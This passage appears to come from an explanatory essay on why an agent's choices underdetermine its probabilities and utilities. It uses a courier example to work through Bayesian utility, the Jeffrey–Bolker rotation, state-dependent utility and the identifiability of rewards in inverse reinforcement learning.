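The same freedom is easier to see if we write utility as a probability too. *Bayesian utility* (Nesov, 2009) starts with positive utilities, multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, and rescales the products to sum to one. This gives a second distribution, Q, alongside the original P. The expected utility of an option A is then Q(A)/P(A), up to a constant factor.

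In the courier example, arriving on time has a utility of 1 and arriving late has a utility of 0. The van and the bicycle are equally likely beforehand, so P is 0.5 for each, while Q is 0.6 for the van and 0.4 for the bicycle. The ratio Q/P is therefore 1.2 for the van and 0.8 for the bicycle, in the same proportion as their chances of arriving on time, 0.9 and 0.6.

Q is also the posterior distribution given success if the probability of success is linear in utility, as in Cooper's encoding. Q depends on both the agent's preferences and its beliefs, whereas active inference's preferred distribution contains only preferences. A very good outcome therefore has a low Q if the agent thinks it unlikely.

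Nesov points out that mixing P and Q in suitable proportions gives another pair of distributions that represents the same preferences. The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation is one such mixture. He concludes that a prior is part of an agent's preferences, and that P is not inherently about knowledge.

Still, utilities alone cannot explain every choice. If outcomes a, b and c are equally probable and the agent prefers a to b and b to c, it must prefer "a or c" to "b or c". An agent with the opposite preference must consider b more probable than a. For example, if the utilities are 3, 2 and 0 and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, "a or c" has an expected utility of 0.6 and "b or c" has one of about 1.1, because a is much less probable than c while b is more probable than c.

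### Why the exponential tilt is different

Conditioning on success with the exponential encoding multiplies each probability by exp(u/τ) but does not change the utilities. In the mountain example, this reversed the order of the two routes.

Dividing the utilities by the same exponential does not always solve the problem. The table compares the two tilts for the bet on heads and a sure 0.45, with β = 1 and τ = 1.

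| Probabilities and utilities | Bet on heads | Sure 0.45 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.45 | Bet |
| Multiplied and divided by 1 + u | 0.33 | 0.31 | Bet |
| Multiplied and divided by exp(u) | 0.27 | 0.29 | Sure 0.45 |

Each new score is the old expected utility U divided by the average of the factor. To keep every ranking, that average must depend only on U. The average of 1 + βu is 1 + βU, but the average of exp(u) also depends on how widely the outcomes vary. Apart from an overall multiple, 1 + βu is the only factor that works for all gambles.

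### Three dualities

Rosas and colleagues fit both tilts into a more general scheme. They describe decision problems using three components: the probability of each trajectory, its return, and a rule for combining uncertain returns into one score. Each of their three dualities keeps one component fixed and moves part of the description between the other two.

| Duality | Kept fixed | Can be exchanged |
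|---|---|---|
| Object | Combining rule | Probabilities and returns |
| Assessment | Probabilities | Returns and combining rule |
| Representation | Returns | Probabilities and combining rule |

The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation and the identity between expected utility and cross-entropy both belong to the object duality. Probabilities and payoffs can even swap roles completely. If punctuality is worth 3 and lateness 1, the van's expected utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Someone could instead treat 3/4 and 1/4 as fixed probabilities and let the van determine the payoffs, 3.6 and 0.4, which gives the same expected utility, 3/4 × 3.6 + 1/4 × 0.4 = 2.8.

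Exact conditioning is an example of the assessment duality, because an observer can attribute the agent's taste for risk either to the returns or to the combining rule. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the observer cannot tell from those choices whether the agent values outcomes unusually or treats risk unusually.

Under the representation duality, pessimism can also be described as a change in beliefs. Suppose the courier judges each vehicle by the average of the worst half of its outcomes. The van is late 10 per cent of the time, so late deliveries make up a fifth of its worst half and it scores −0.2. The bicycle scores −0.8. A courier who took ordinary averages but thought lateness twice as likely would give the same scores. These altered probabilities depend on which outcomes are worst, so nobody could calculate them without knowing the returns.

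### When money is worth more in the rain

The strange beliefs in the coin example give an observer a reason to reject the rotation. Another kind of ambiguity arises without strange beliefs when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world.

Suppose the courier is indifferent between winning €10 if it rains tomorrow and winning €10 if it stays dry. The courier may think rain has a probability of 1/2 and value money equally in either case, or may think rain has a probability of 1/3 and value money twice as much on wet days, when it can pay for a taxi. The two prizes have equal expected utility under the second explanation too, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Both explanations also predict the same choices for every other bet on the weather, because those choices depend only on the product of probability and utility.

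Savage obtains a unique probability by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that his axioms do not imply this assumption, so no choice can confirm it. Without it, infinitely many prior distributions fit the same preferences. So even if people have probabilistic beliefs, the claim that Savage's method finds them is untestable.

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind studied the problem in 1983, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in 1990. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms for utilities that depend on events, which leave the probabilities undetermined. They then offer an economic reason for choosing one distribution as the agent's subjective probabilities.

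Changing the prize in a bet can reveal the problem without solving it. Suppose the courier thinks rain has a probability of 1/3, and that money is worth twice as much to the courier on a wet day as on a dry one, and an umbrella four times as much. An observer who assumes constant utilities will infer a 50 per cent chance of rain from bets for money and 67 per cent from bets for umbrellas. Because the two estimates differ, the observer can conclude that the value of at least one prize depends on the weather, but can't tell which one.

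Financial traders price contracts with risk-neutral probabilities, which combine how likely an event is with how valuable money would be if that event happened. A commenter on Demski's post cites them as a familiar example of moving value into probability.

### Rewards now or rewards later

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Here, too, many answers fit, even if the observer knows the agent's beliefs about how actions lead to new states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise discounted reward with an entropy bonus. They prove that, for any function V over states, the reward

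r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

makes the observed policy π optimal, with V as its soft value function. They explain the freedom by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Suppose the courier is either at home or at the depot and at each step chooses where to be next. From either place, an observer sees the courier choose home half the time and the depot half the time. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the table gives two reward functions that fit this behaviour. The first sets V to 0 in both places, and the second sets it to 1 at the depot and 0 at home.

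| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to home | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Home to depot | −0.69 | −1.59 |
| Depot to depot | −0.69 | −0.59 |
| Depot to home | −0.69 | 0.31 |

Under the first reward, the courier has no preference about where to be. Under the second, going to the depot gives 0.9 less reward than going home, but being at the depot at the next step is worth 1 more than being at home. Discounting reduces that 1 to 0.9, so the two effects cancel.

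They stop cancelling if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, the later benefit is worth only 0.5, so the courier would choose home 59.9 per cent of the time under the second reward but still 50 per cent under the first. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover a reward up to a constant from its optimal policies under two different discount factors, or in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough.

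Observing behaviour in a second, different environment may not help. Suppose a road closure diverts trips from one depot to another. Adding the same value to both depots, in the way shown above, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged both before and after the closure, so the observer still can't tell how the courier values depots relative to home. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* states the general condition. Identification fails if a non-trivial adjustment based on V in one environment leads to the same reward as another based on a possibly different function in the second.

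The observer may also watch two agents instead of one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers experts who share a reward function but face different transitions and discount factors. It is a strong assumption that two people share a reward function; the equivalent for one person is assuming that their reward function stays the same when they move to a new environment.

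Without the entropy bonus, behaviour reveals much less, since an optimal agent may take only one action in each state. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward would then make every policy optimal. They also argue that many existing methods resolve the ambiguity by treating V as constant, which amounts to assuming the agent is short-sighted. In the example, this assumption selects the first reward function, though the courier's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

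### Learning, reports and internal structure

Nesov shows that both P and Q follow Bayes' rule, so a rotated pair continues to match the original after any evidence. We therefore cannot tell which pair is right just by watching an agent's choices change as it learns, even though we might expect evidence to change its beliefs and leave its utilities alone.

The way an agent's choices change when it learns something does show how strong it considers the evidence, but not how likely it thought rain was to begin with. If it thinks a forecast of rain is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, hearing the forecast doubles the weight it gives to prizes paid in the rain relative to prizes paid on dry days, whichever explanation of the €10 bets is correct.

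The observer can better separate utilities from beliefs by assuming that long experience makes beliefs accurate. Suppose the courier has seen years of records in which it rains on a third of days, and is still indifferent between the two €10 prizes. Believing that rain has a probability of 1/2 would mean ignoring the records. More plausibly, money is worth twice as much to the courier on wet days.

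The same assumption counts against the rotated beliefs about the coin. If utility is the courier's total winnings, these beliefs make the probability of winning a bet on a fair coin depend on how much the courier has already won. With β = 1, the probability is 66.7 per cent for the first bet and 52.4 per cent for the next bet after nine wins.

This approach works less well if values can change too. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents that refine their values, and prove that this refinement can be worthwhile in the same sense as gathering information. If such an agent chooses differently after an experience, its values, its beliefs or both may have changed.

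Asking the courier for a probability seems more direct, but paying for accuracy brings the ambiguity back. Suppose the payment is a log score in small amounts of money, and money is worth twice as much in the rain. A courier who believes that rain has a probability of 1/3 gets the highest expected utility by reporting 1/2, because

(1/3) × 2 × log q + (2/3) × 1 × log(1 − q)

is greatest at q = 1/2. The log score rewards an honest report only if the payment has the same value in every state. An unpaid report avoids this distortion, but then the observer has to trust the courier.

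Some theorists treat beliefs as evidence in their own right instead of deriving them from preferences. Joyce (1999) proves a Bolker-style theorem that starts with both probability and preference. A commenter on Demski's post similarly argues for the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which justifies probabilities by the consistency of beliefs before introducing utilities.

If the agent is a program, an observer may be able to inspect it. A courier program might have one component that forecasts the weather and another that stores the value of each delivery. There are good grounds for calling the forecasts beliefs if the same component also supplies forecasts for tasks with other goals, and if changing the stored values alters the program's choices but not its forecasts. Two programs that always make the same choices could still differ in whether they are organised this way.

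An agent need not have a separate utility function. Demski finds it practical to think of agents as estimating the value of events directly, rather than deriving those estimates from a utility function. He considers this closer to how people think, because comparing two events is much easier than assigning a utility to a complete description of the world. Someone inspecting such an agent could find its estimates but no separate utility function behind them.
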